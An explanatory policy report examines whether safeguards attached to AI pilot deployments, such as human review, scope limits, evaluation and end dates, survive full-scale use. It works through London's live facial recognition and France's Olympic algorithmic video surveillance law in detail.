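# Do safeguards attached to AI pilot deployments survive the move to full-scale operation?

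## What counts as a pilot safeguard, and how to tell whether it survived

A pilot, or trial, is a use of a system that is limited in time, place or number of people, and that its operator presents as a test before a decision on wider use. Police forces, welfare offices and child protection agencies have piloted artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and AI companies do something similar when they give a new model to a small group of users first. The operator usually attaches conditions, such as limiting police use of the software to certain events, requiring a caseworker to check each result, or having outside researchers measure the effects before anyone decides whether to continue.

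People often consent to a system because of these conditions. A parliament, regulator or neighbourhood that would refuse a permanent system may accept a six-month trial in which a person checks every result. If the system later runs across a whole country without those checks, it is no longer what they agreed to. Whether the safeguards survive the move to full-scale operation therefore matters to anyone deciding, based on a pilot's terms, whether to allow it.

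### Pilots and scale-up

The label "pilot" is not very informative by itself. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, requires most of them to list each AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a pilot as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity", which is nearly circular.

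The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and a legal adviser to the government, set out a stricter definition in a 2019 study of policy experiments in all fields. Under this definition, an experiment needs a hypothesis that officials are really unsure about, a method of evaluation, and a time limit after which the earlier arrangements return unless someone decides to continue. The court also warns against taking the word "experimental" in a law at face value, since governments sometimes use it to make a difficult reform easier to introduce.

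English research supports this. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, argues that piloting is a policy tool in its own right as well as a means of research. *Policy Pilots and Evaluation*, from the British policy research unit PIRU, lists several purposes for pilots, including experimentation, early implementation and showing others how best to carry out a policy. An official who runs a demonstration has usually already decided that the policy will go ahead, so a promise to evaluate before deciding means much less than it appears to. Even so, the French definition suits the question less well than a broad one that covers whatever an operator presents as a test, because the public also relies on the promises made for badly designed trials.

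Scale-up is the move from a pilot to wider use, and it can happen in three ways:

- More cases: a welfare office that scored 500 applications during the trial scores 50,000 a year, in the same city and under the same rules.
- More places: a police force takes cameras that it tried out in one district to every district, including some where nobody heard about the trial.
- More purposes: an agency that bought software to find missing children starts using it to find shoplifters.

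The last of these is called function creep when it happens gradually and goes beyond what anyone approved. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. The change is hard to notice because each new use looks like a small extension of the one before, so there may be no moment at which anybody asks for fresh permission. Growth in cases or places is easier to see, but it can alter a safeguard just as much without changing its wording.

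The law does not always put heavier duties on the trial than on full-scale operation. Before a company tests an unreleased high-risk system (one in a sensitive area such as policing) on real people, *Article 60* of the European Union's AI Act requires it to submit a testing plan to a national authority and register the test. *Article 60a*, a 2026 amendment, lets member states allow similar tests for AI in additional regulated products.

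American federal policy, by contrast, requires less of some pilots than of full-scale systems. OMB's Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight among these practices. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt in or out where possible, and staff apply the minimum practices where practicable. For an exempt pilot, one therefore has to check both whether the trial's safeguards lasted and whether the rest of the minimum practices were added at full scale.

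### Six kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a condition meant to limit harm from a system, whether its source is a law, a policy, a contract or a public promise. Six kinds recur in AI pilots:

- A scope limit restricts what a system may be used for, on whom or where. Under Article 60, for example, the testing plan must state the area, the population and the period of the test.
- Human review requires a person to examine the system's output before anyone acts on it, as when a caseworker reads the file before stopping a payment that the software has flagged.
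- An evaluation commitment is a promise to measure a system's effects and to use the result in deciding whether to continue. A ministry might promise parliament an independent study before any vote on a permanent scheme.
- Disclosure tells the public, or the people affected, that the system is in use. Most US agencies, for instance, must post a public version of their AI inventory at least once a year.
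- An end date is a date on which permission lapses unless someone renews it. Article 60 allows a test six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- A named body with power to stop the system can act while the trial is running. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 76*, national market surveillance authorities may suspend or terminate a real-world test, or order changes to it, if they have grounds to think that its conditions are not met.

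Safeguards of the same kind can differ greatly in strength, usually because of their details. End dates are one example. Under Article 60, a company must notify the authority before extending a test, which is less demanding than making a new application. In France, the legislature must set an experiment's end date in the law itself and may not leave it to ministers. Even a date set in law offers limited protection if the experiment can no longer practically be reversed by then. The German Constitutional Court, according to the Conseil d'État, goes further and requires that an experimental law be reversible in practice, taking into account the costs and consequences of the experiment.

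Disclosure and outside control vary in the same way. Companies that test high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration or border control register them in a part of the EU database that only regulators can see. Where national law provides for tacit approval, the EU AI Act also treats an authority's silence for 30 days as approval of a test, so a company can legally begin a test that no official has endorsed.

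### Five outcomes

Each safeguard has one of five outcomes: it was kept, replaced by an equivalent, weakened, dropped, or never working during the pilot. The table illustrates these outcomes with an invented safeguard, which requires a caseworker to read the whole file before stopping any payment the software has flagged.

| Outcome | Meaning | What happens to the invented condition |
|---|---|---|
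| Kept | The condition still binds, and staff follow it at the new scale | Caseworkers read every flagged file |
| Replaced by an equivalent | A different condition protects the same people from the same harm at least as well | A separate appeals team reads every flagged file and can overrule the office |
| Weakened | The condition remains but covers less, binds less or achieves less | Caseworkers read one flagged file in ten |
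| Dropped | The condition has gone, on paper or in practice | Payments stop automatically |
| Never in working order during the pilot | The operator announced the condition, but it did not function even in the trial | Caseworkers never had access to the files |

The last outcome needs its own row because it could otherwise be mistaken for a failure of scale-up. If a safeguard never worked, scaling up did not cause the failure, and the pilot is what needs fixing. In an example from outside AI, a French national agreement of June 2013 on the quality of working life provided for several experiments and a committee to monitor them. According to the press file on the Conseil d'État's 2019 study, *Développer et améliorer les expérimentations*, the committee had never met.

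Assigning an outcome requires comparing the document that set the trial's terms, the document that governs later use, and what people actually did. Comparing the two documents reveals conditions that were rewritten or left out. Comparing the later document with practice reveals rules that are still written down but not followed. Practice during the trial also needs checking, because a condition that never worked could otherwise appear to have worked at the start. Where documents and practice conflict, practice decides the outcome. Often there is no record of practice, and then the most anyone can establish is that the wording survived.

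Whether a safeguard survived depends as much on the numbers as on the wording of the rule. Suppose one reviewer handles 20 flagged cases in an eight-hour day, or 24 minutes per case. If the system grows to 400 flagged cases a day and the office still has one reviewer, each case gets 72 seconds. The rule that a person must review every case is still in place, and the office may be able to show that somebody clicked "approve" 400 times. But if the reviewer can no longer read the files in that time, the safeguard counts as "weakened".

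Evaluation commitments need similar care, because an evaluation can take place without doing what its sponsors promised. In 2017 and 2018 the French national police tried out body cameras during identity checks and assessed them only on feedback from officers who had volunteered, without the views of the people they stopped. France also tested a new income support scheme, the *revenu de solidarité active*, from 2007, with what the Conseil d'État considered a remarkably good design, but extended it to the whole country on 1 June 2009, before the final evaluation. An evaluation commitment includes a promise to use the result in the decision, so a sound study that arrives after the decision only partly fulfils it.

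None of the five outcomes shows by itself whether the operator behaved well. An agency that learns from a trial should sometimes change the trial's terms. If a careful study found that a manual check caught no errors and delayed urgent payments, for example, dropping the check would be reasonable. A justified revision differs from erosion in why and how the change was made. The Conseil d'État applies a similar test to end dates, treating an extension as legitimate if the first period yielded too little information and the evaluation needs a longer one. The same reasoning extends to other safeguards. A revision is justified if evidence supports it, if someone with the authority to decide does so openly before the practice changes, and if the people the old condition protected are not left exposed to the harm it addressed. Erosion typically happens without such a decision. Staff stop applying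 the safeguard, or the operator amends the rule afterwards to match what staff already do.

Good documentation helps to tell the two apart but does not prove that a change was sound. Under Memorandum M-25-21, a chief AI officer who exempts a high-impact system from a minimum practice must give written reasons based on a risk assessment of that system, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and, as far as law and policy allow, publish a summary. Most changes to a pilot are documented far less thoroughly. But one permitted ground for a waiver is that compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an agency could meet that ground while the people affected lose protection and get nothing in its place. The safeguard would then still count as "dropped" or "weakened".

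### The nine cases and their limits

Seven of the nine cases come from policing, welfare and child protection: live facial recognition in London, algorithmic video surveillance in France, automated welfare debts in Australia, a fraud model for benefit advances in Britain, a welfare fraud pilot in Amsterdam, a police risk list in Chicago and a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The other two concern frontier model developers' limited first releases and their promises to test models for dangerous abilities. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time.

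The frontier cases involve staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first, then widens access in steps, using the time between steps to look for harms and fix them. The term had a narrower sense in 2019, when OpenAI published increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes. A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *staged release*, notes that the term now loosely covers any narrow release that comes before a broad one.

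Staged release is comparable to the public-sector pilots because it also limits exposure now so that a later decision can be better informed. It has also entered regulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a commentary on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists staged access among the measures a developer can take when a model's risks are unacceptable. The comparison has limits, since a company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall a model once others have copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version.

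Each case had to have an early stage, or an early promise, with written conditions, and enough later evidence to check whether those conditions were met. The set includes Amsterdam's cancelled pilot because looking only at systems that expanded would leave out trials whose safeguards worked by stopping them.

The need for evidence probably makes the nine cases look worse than pilots in general. Court cases, public inquiries and newspaper investigations produce documents, and they tend to follow trouble. An agency that ran a modest trial, kept every condition and expanded without complaint may have left only a press release. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a safeguard that lapsed without anybody noticing leaves no court judgment either.

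Nine cases selected in this way cannot yield a survival rate, and probably no one could calculate one at present. In France, the records are thin even on what became of the pilots themselves. The Conseil d'État identified 269 experiments under the main constitutional provision since 2003, of which 116 had finished by the time of its 2019 study. The authorities had extended 28 of these to general use and abandoned 23. The outcome of the other 65, more than half, was unknown. The share extended to general use could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 80 percent, even though the constitution requires such experiments to have a limited purpose and duration. The count also does not cover what happened to the conditions attached to each experiment.

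## Live facial recognition in London: from ten trials to routine use

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, has left a much fuller record than most of those French experiments. It first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. The software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police list. The Met had held ten trials by February 2019, began routine operations a year later, and used the system 231 times in 2025. Researchers watched six of the trials from the control room, an ethics panel set conditions for further use, and campaigners took the Met to court. The record is weakest on what the system costs and whether it reduces crime.

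### How the system works

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of face images. A camera on a van or lamp post then films people as they walk past. For each face, the software computes a template, a set of numbers describing the features, and scores its similarity to the template of every face on the watchlist. If a score is above a threshold the police have chosen, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the match and decides whether to stop the person. The person may be arrested, or let go after showing who they are. This account is based on *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, and wants the Met to stop using the technology.

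Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. Error figures from street operations cover only false alerts, because nobody can count the wanted people the cameras missed.

### Ten trials, six of them observed

The Met held nine of its trials in London and one at the Hull docks, where it was helping Humberside Police. The London trials took place at the Carnival, at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in Whitehall, in Soho, in central Romford and at a shopping centre in Stratford. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six trials, between June 2018 and February 2019. The Met let them into control rooms, briefings and planning meetings, and a research council paid for their work.

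*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes six trials in which the system raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray set aside three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert for the same person, leaving 42. Officers compared the images and rejected 16 of these. They tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases but lost four people, usually in a crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched to the watchlist and eight correctly matched.

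Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19 percent, were therefore verifiably correct. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or of the four who got away, so some of those alerts may also have been correct. The most reliable figure is for the 22 completed stops, of which 14, or 64 percent, involved the wrong person. With so few stops, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent.

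Human review worked unevenly in these trials. At every briefing, senior officers told their teams that a computer match was not enough to establish identity, and reviewers filtered out 16 alerts. Fussey and Murray nevertheless saw a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to street officers while still deciding whether a match was credible, and each time the officers tried to stop the person. At the second Romford trial, street officers received the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled the control room's decisions to leave somebody alone, but never its decisions to stop somebody.

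The trials also mixed research with policing, which made consent difficult. People have a right to avoid a research study, but officers at the trials treated those who avoided the cameras as suspicious and arrested some of them for lesser offences than those the Met had used to justify the deployment. Avoiding the cameras meant crossing the street at some sites and taking an 18-minute detour at another.

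Fussey and Murray's main criticism of the trial design was that the Met had concentrated on whether the software worked. They found no clear research plan for learning whether it was useful to the police. The Conseil d'État's standard requires an experiment to have a real uncertainty and a method for resolving it. The trials met that standard for the software but hardly did so for its use in policing. The Met described the trials more broadly in a reply that appears in IT Pro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*, as a way to learn in different situations and develop its use of the technology before launch.

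South Wales Police ran the other large British trial, between May 2017 and March 2018. The Home Office, the interior ministry, provided most of the funding on the condition that the trial be independently evaluated, and researchers at Cardiff University carried out the evaluation. The Met paid for its own trials, so no outside funder could require one.

### The Ethics Panel's five conditions

The London Policing Ethics Panel, which the mayor set up to advise on policing issues that affect public confidence, published its final report on the trials in May 2019. According to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), the panel wanted the police to use the technology only if they could meet five conditions:

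1. The overall benefits to public safety are great enough to outweigh any public distrust.
2. Evidence shows that the technology will not produce gender or racial bias in police operations.
3. Officers assess and authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate for a specific purpose.
4. Operators have training in the risks and understand that they are accountable.
5. The Met and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the intrusion.

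The panel advised against further trials until the Met had fully reviewed two independent evaluations and was confident of meeting the conditions, but it did not oppose the technology in principle. Lander (2019) reported in *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment* that the force would complete both evaluations before using the system. In The Independent's *'Death knell' for facial recognition as watchdog finds technology must 'significantly' improve*, a spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, went further, saying the Met must deploy it only if the panel's recommendations were met.

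Neither the panel nor the mayor could enforce this. The panel only advises, and Khan has since described deployment as an operational decision for the Met alone. In July 2019 Fussey and Murray warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful. Routine use began in Stratford on 11 February 2020.

Garbett quotes a December 2025 answer in which Khan said the panel had recently assessed the Met against the five conditions, and that the panel's recommendations now guided his oversight. Khan did not say which conditions the force had met.

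The requirement to authorise each deployment is the best documented safeguard. The Met's published policy allows a deployment only for a listed purpose and at a permitted kind of location. A superintendent or more senior officer must find it proportionate, although an inspector can authorise an urgent deployment until a superintendent takes over. Officers must compile the watchlist no more than 24 hours beforehand and delete it afterwards. In April 2026 Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing and crime, wrote to Garbett that City Hall was satisfied with the Met's documentation, internal governance and controls. On paper, the Met has kept this condition, though its rules are now both more explicit and much more permissive than they were during the trials.

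### Longer lists, more places and new uses

The smallest trial watchlist held 42 faces, on Remembrance Sunday 2017, and the largest held 2,401, at the first Romford trial. The lists grew from 306 faces in July 2018 to 2,226 that December. Some planners had argued that longer lists would bring more matches, but Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between the two. By 2025 the lists held over 15,000 faces, more than six times as many as the longest trial list.

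The grounds for inclusion on watchlists widened too. In a statement published in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the Met said that watchlists in the final trials held only people wanted for violent offences. Its current policy covers people wanted by the courts, people linked to serious crime, people subject to court orders, and sex offenders and others whom several agencies jointly supervise. Theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest in the Met's first annual report. Under the scheme set out earlier, the restriction to violent offences counts as dropped. The Met made the change openly in a published policy, but has not shown that the technology's benefits in theft cases justify the wider list.

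Garbett cites an investigation by Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, which found in December 2025 that the Met's lists had also included children as young as 12, with an average of 105 under-18s on each list. Missing people, whom supporters often say the technology helps, were not on the lists when Garbett asked officers in 2026.

The Met deployed the system three times in 2020, not at all in 2021, six times in 2022, 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. The Met has now used it in almost every part of London, most often in Westminster, Croydon and Newham. Newham's council voted in January 2023 against police use of the system in the borough, but the Met has used it there 31 times since.

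#### Fixed cameras in Croydon and the West End

The Met's cameras were mounted on vans until October 2025, when it began a pilot with cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at either end of North End, a pedestrian street in Croydon. IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* explains that staff could watch the feeds remotely and that the cameras were on only while officers were on the ground. This restriction on when the cameras run is important because it separates a police operation from round-the-clock monitoring. Garbett points out that people in the street cannot tell whether a fixed camera is on.

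The pilot ran until March 2026. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, one for roughly every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 percent. Without figures for similar town centres that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

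The Croydon pilot looks more like a demonstration than a test. According to Garbett, the Met announced permanent cameras there in March 2025, seven months before the pilot began. The force promised an evaluation but didn't say when the pilot would end. Croydon councillors told Garbett that the force never held the local consultation it had promised. By June 2026 the Met was planning to have fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that there would be permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of Europe's busiest shopping streets, from December.

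#### Protests and handheld devices

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, told the London Assembly in November 2025 that the force had not yet used live facial recognition at a protest. He said he was nervous about discouraging protesters, but would consider using it at a particularly violent protest if intelligence suggested that many wanted people would attend, a threshold that had not yet been met. The Met first used the system at a protest in May 2026. Whatever the merits of that decision, a limit of this kind gives protesters little to rely on, because Rowley had described it in answer to a question and the force itself decided when an event met it.

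In November 2026 the Met began a trial of handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. Officers choose whose face to scan with these devices, whereas a fixed camera scans everyone who passes. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that officers can now scan people's faces in the street without their consent. Garbett had already found that the Met's 2025–26 budget included £763,000 for handheld facial recognition at a time when the Met's website said it did not use the technology.

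These steps follow the usual pattern of function creep. Police extended facial recognition from vans to fixed cameras and from shopping streets to protest routes, then added a system that identifies one person at a time alongside the one that searches crowds.

### Error rates and the officer's decision

The Met's first annual report on the technology covers the year to September 2025. In that time the system scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. The force counted ten of the alerts as false and made 962 arrests, none of them because of a false alert. Two error rates follow:

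- Per face: 10 ÷ 3,147,436 = 0.0003 percent, or about one in 315,000.
- Per alert: 10 ÷ 2,077 = 0.48 percent, or about one in 208.

BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported the per-face rate, which the Met uses. It describes the risk to somebody walking past a camera. The per-alert rate matters more to an officer, who needs to know how likely an alert is to be for the wrong person.

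Neither rate is directly comparable with the 64 percent from the trials, which is a share of completed stops. The per-face rate is a share of all faces scanned, and almost all of those people were never on the list and never caused an alert. The per-alert rate is closer, but Fussey and Murray counted errors only after officers had filtered out doubtful alerts, and they treated alerts without an identity check as unverified. If the Met counted alerts as correct unless someone disproved them, its per-alert rate would be too low.

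The number of wanted people in the crowd also affects the per-alert error rate. Suppose 300,000 people walk past and the software makes one false alert. If it also correctly spots 200 people on the list, one alert in 201 is wrong. If it correctly spots only one, half of the alerts are wrong, although the number of false alerts is the same. Longer watchlists tend to produce more correct alerts, which alone can lower the per-alert error rate, but they also give the software more chances to make a false match, which can raise it.

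Stops still allow a rough like-for-like comparison with the trials. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people the system had wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four. If all 962 arrests came from alerts, officers stopped at least 968 people, six of whom had been misidentified. That is at most 0.6 percent of stops, compared with 64 percent in the trials. The Met classified its own alerts, and the lists and operating conditions had changed, but a difference this large almost certainly reflects a real improvement.

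Human review has not been overwhelmed by the number of alerts either. The observed trials produced about eight alerts each, and the Met averaged roughly ten across around 200 deployments in the year of the annual report. Growth therefore came mainly from running the system more often and did not leave each reviewer with hundreds of cases. The requirement that an officer decide on each stop counts as kept, but it now contributes less to preventing mistaken stops. Officers went on to speak to six of the ten people wrongly flagged, so most of the protection comes from the software and its threshold. An officer who sees one wrong alert in 208 may also find it harder to doubt the next one.

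The Ethics Panel's condition on bias is harder to judge. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on who walked past the cameras. If 40 percent of those people were Black and errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about once in 80 times; if half were Black, about once in 18. A watchlist with many Black faces would also create more chances of a false match with a Black passer-by. Comer-Schwartz relies on independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, for assurance about bias at the threshold the Met uses. That assurance applies only at that threshold, so lowering it would require new tests.

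Even if the algorithm were unbiased, the choice of sites could expose some groups to more scanning than others. By Garbett's count, 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a smaller share of White residents than the London average. The Met selects many sites because they are crime hotspots, meaning small areas whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the district. That may explain the pattern, but residents of those wards still pass the cameras more often.

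### Evaluation, cost and disclosure

Disclosure about individual deployments has improved. The Met now publishes the location, alerts and arrests for each one, whereas it published nothing detailed about the trials until July 2018, when five of the ten had already taken place. The annual report appeared on 31 October 2025, more than five years after routine use began and a month after the date the mayor had given.

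Disclosure on the street may have become less useful, although disclosure to people who look for it online seems to have improved. At almost every observed trial, people could read a sign about the cameras before they came into range. Garbett has since seen deployments outside stations, markets and shopping centres where people reached the sign only after they were in range. Fixed cameras also remove the most obvious warning, a large police van. Someone whom officers stop because of an alert has no right to a written record of it.

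The evaluation commitment has fared worse. In 2019 Fussey and Murray identified the lack of a plan for measuring the technology's usefulness to the police, and that gap was never properly filled. Garbett asked for the total cost of deployments and the number of officers at them. The mayor answered that the Met does not collate specific costs because it uses the technology in support of wider operations. The force said it could not give exact officer numbers because deployments are "dynamic". Nobody submitted a business case, probably because the spending, in the mayor's words, "did not constitute new investment". The only totals on record are partial: more than £220,000 for the trials, and an estimated £500,000 for hardware and software up to 2023.

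The Met maintains that the system makes officers more productive at crime hotspots and spares them slower, more intrusive ways of finding wanted people. This is plausible, since an officer looking for one suspect might otherwise have to make repeated home visits. But productivity is output divided by input, and the Met has published only the output. If a deployment that leads to five arrests takes ten officers four hours, each arrest takes eight officer-hours; if it takes thirty officers, each arrest takes 24. The published figures therefore don't show whether the system is more productive than ordinary policing. An independent audit has reportedly been delayed, which leaves the force's own figures as the main evidence while it expands its use of the system. The technical evaluation took place, but the promise as a whole counts as weakened because nobody has tested the policing benefits in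 a way that could have changed the decision.

### The case for expansion and the case against

The arrests are the police's strongest argument for live facial recognition. The 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 included 549 wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. Of more than 1,400 people arrested since routine use began, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. By July 2026 arrests had passed 2,100, according to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

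Many of these people had already missed a court date or broken court-imposed conditions, so officers were enforcing judges' decisions. Officers also used the system for supervision at the 2026 Carnival, where they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches. Rowley, whose force has a tight budget, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep up with criminals. A supporter can add that officers who rely on memory and descriptions instead also make mistaken stops, and that nobody publishes the error rate for those.

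Critics' first concern is the people who are scanned or stopped but not arrested. Police scanned about 3,270 faces for every arrest, and Garbett compares walking past the cameras to taking part in an identity parade without having done anything to attract suspicion. In calendar year 2025 officers stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, nearly as many as the 1,130 they arrested. In most of these 925 cases the system had correctly identified somebody on the watchlist, but officers found no reason for an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) fears that the cameras will make London feel "like an open prison". The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality regulator, has warned that using them at protests could deter people from exercising their rights.

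Greater accuracy does not resolve this disagreement. Finding wanted people this way does little harm, even at 3,270 scans per arrest, if a scan that finds nothing does the passer-by practically no harm. But if the scan is itself a search, even a perfect system would search thousands of people without suspicion for each arrest, and a wider network would search more. Support also depends on the offence. In the Ethics Panel's 2019 survey, about 57 percent of Londoners found police use acceptable, but about 83 percent supported it for finding serious offenders. Support was lower among younger people, at 45 percent of those aged 16 to 24.

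More recent polling, described in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), shows that most Londoners have concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance. People can have concerns and still accept the technology, so this does not prove that opinion has turned. But it does make it hard to say that the panel's first condition has been met, because that condition requires weighing safety benefits against distrust, and the benefits have not been properly evaluated. The 2019 survey also suggests that public support is strongest for a narrower system than the one the Met now runs.

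### What the courts decided, and the law the government has promised

No Act of Parliament specifically authorises the police to use live facial recognition. Forces rely on their general common-law powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, during its trial. He challenged this legal basis, and the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020.

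The court found three faults. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was deficient as a result. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. But the court rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate, and police could continue using the technology if they wrote better rules and checked for bias.

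The Met's detailed policy has to be read in light of that judgment. A court heard a challenge to the policy in January 2026. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, whom the system had wrongly matched outside London Bridge station in February 2024. Thompson was on his way home from volunteering with a group that protects young people from knife crime. Officers held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport. The incident falls outside the period of the annual report, so it is not among the ten false alerts.

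The claimants lost their case in April 2026, when the High Court held that the policy complied with human rights law and that their rights had not been breached. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* stresses the court's view that the policy's safeguards were clear and effective. Teddington Nub News' *Met Police wins judicial review into the use of live facial recognition* quotes the judges' view that people could foresee the consequences of travelling through an area with the cameras "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances".

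The judgment is a substantial win for the Met, because it answers the main doubt that Fussey and Murray raised in 2019 and the fault that the Court of Appeal found in South Wales. But a judicial review tests whether a public body acted lawfully, so the court was not asked whether the technology is worth its cost or whether the Met had kept its promises from the trials. The court also ruled in April, before the protest deployment in May and the handheld trial in November, so it could not examine either. Rules that are clear enough for a court can still allow watchlists many times longer than those in the trials.

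The gap in outside control predates the case. During the trials, the Met's website listed the Information Commissioner's Office, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Biometrics Commissioner as monitoring and regulating its use of the technology. But the Biometrics Commissioner's office told Fussey and Murray that this was outside its legal remit, so that part of the oversight never worked. City Hall sits on the Met's facial recognition board only as an observer.

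The government now proposes to fill the gap. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 and replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework with specific powers and duties, and a single independent oversight body to take over and extend the work of the existing ones. Under the plans:

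- Police could use facial recognition only where it is proportionate and led by intelligence, when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area.
- Police technologies would have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- All forces would have to follow a legal code of practice, which ministers would write in consultation with the new body.
- The new body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

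The injunction would give a specialist regulator real power to stop the system for the first time. The limit on scope looks weaker. The Met averaged about five arrests per deployment in 2025, so officers could honestly believe on almost any day that wanted people might be on Oxford Street. Comer-Schwartz had asked the government for an agreed threshold of "serious harm" for intrusive tools, which would have restored something like the restriction in the final trials, but the Home Office's announcement does not include one. Big Brother Watch had called for the Met to halt deployments until Parliament had legislated. The government instead paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales, and the Met's handheld trial was under way within about two weeks of the announcement.

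## Algorithmic video surveillance in France: an experiment with an end date

Unlike Britain, France passed a law before its trial began. The law, written for the 2024 Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators use software to analyse live surveillance video, but only at certain events, for certain kinds of incident, without facial recognition, and until 31 March 2025. The permission expired on that date. Supporters have tried twice to extend or revive it, the second time through a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps.

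### What the software detects

Unlike live facial recognition, which searches for specific people, algorithmic video surveillance detects situations. Developers train the software on short video clips with and without the situation it is meant to detect. Before an event, staff set a detection zone for each camera, such as a tunnel that passengers may not enter, and a threshold, such as more than five people per square metre. When the software finds a match, it sends an operator an alert with the camera, the time and the type of incident.

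The two products in the French trial did not mark the part of the image that had caused the alert, so operators had to find it themselves. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, would have liked a marker, but SNCF, the national railway, preferred to let its operators judge the image. These details, and most of the figures below, come from the official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées au moyen de systèmes* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025).

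### The conditions in the 2023 law

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 and its decrees set the following conditions:

- **Events:** Operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. This included the surrounding area and the transport serving the event.
- **Detections:** The software could look for eight kinds of incident, which appear in the table below.
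- **Facial recognition:** The law banned it, along with all other biometric identification and any link to other files of personal data.
- **Human confirmation:** The software could only draw attention to an incident. No decision about an individual, and no prosecution, could rest on an alert alone.
- **Authorisation:** A prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, for a month at most. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, added that the prefect must end a use immediately if the reasons for it no longer apply.
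- **Disclosure:** Operators had to inform the public beforehand, with some exceptions.
- **Evaluation:** A committee of legislators, independent experts and users of the system had to report three months before the end. Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement N° CL201*, secured a requirement to publish the report online.
- **End date:** The permission lapsed on 31 March 2025. Some press reports describe this date as an extension, but it was in the law from the start.

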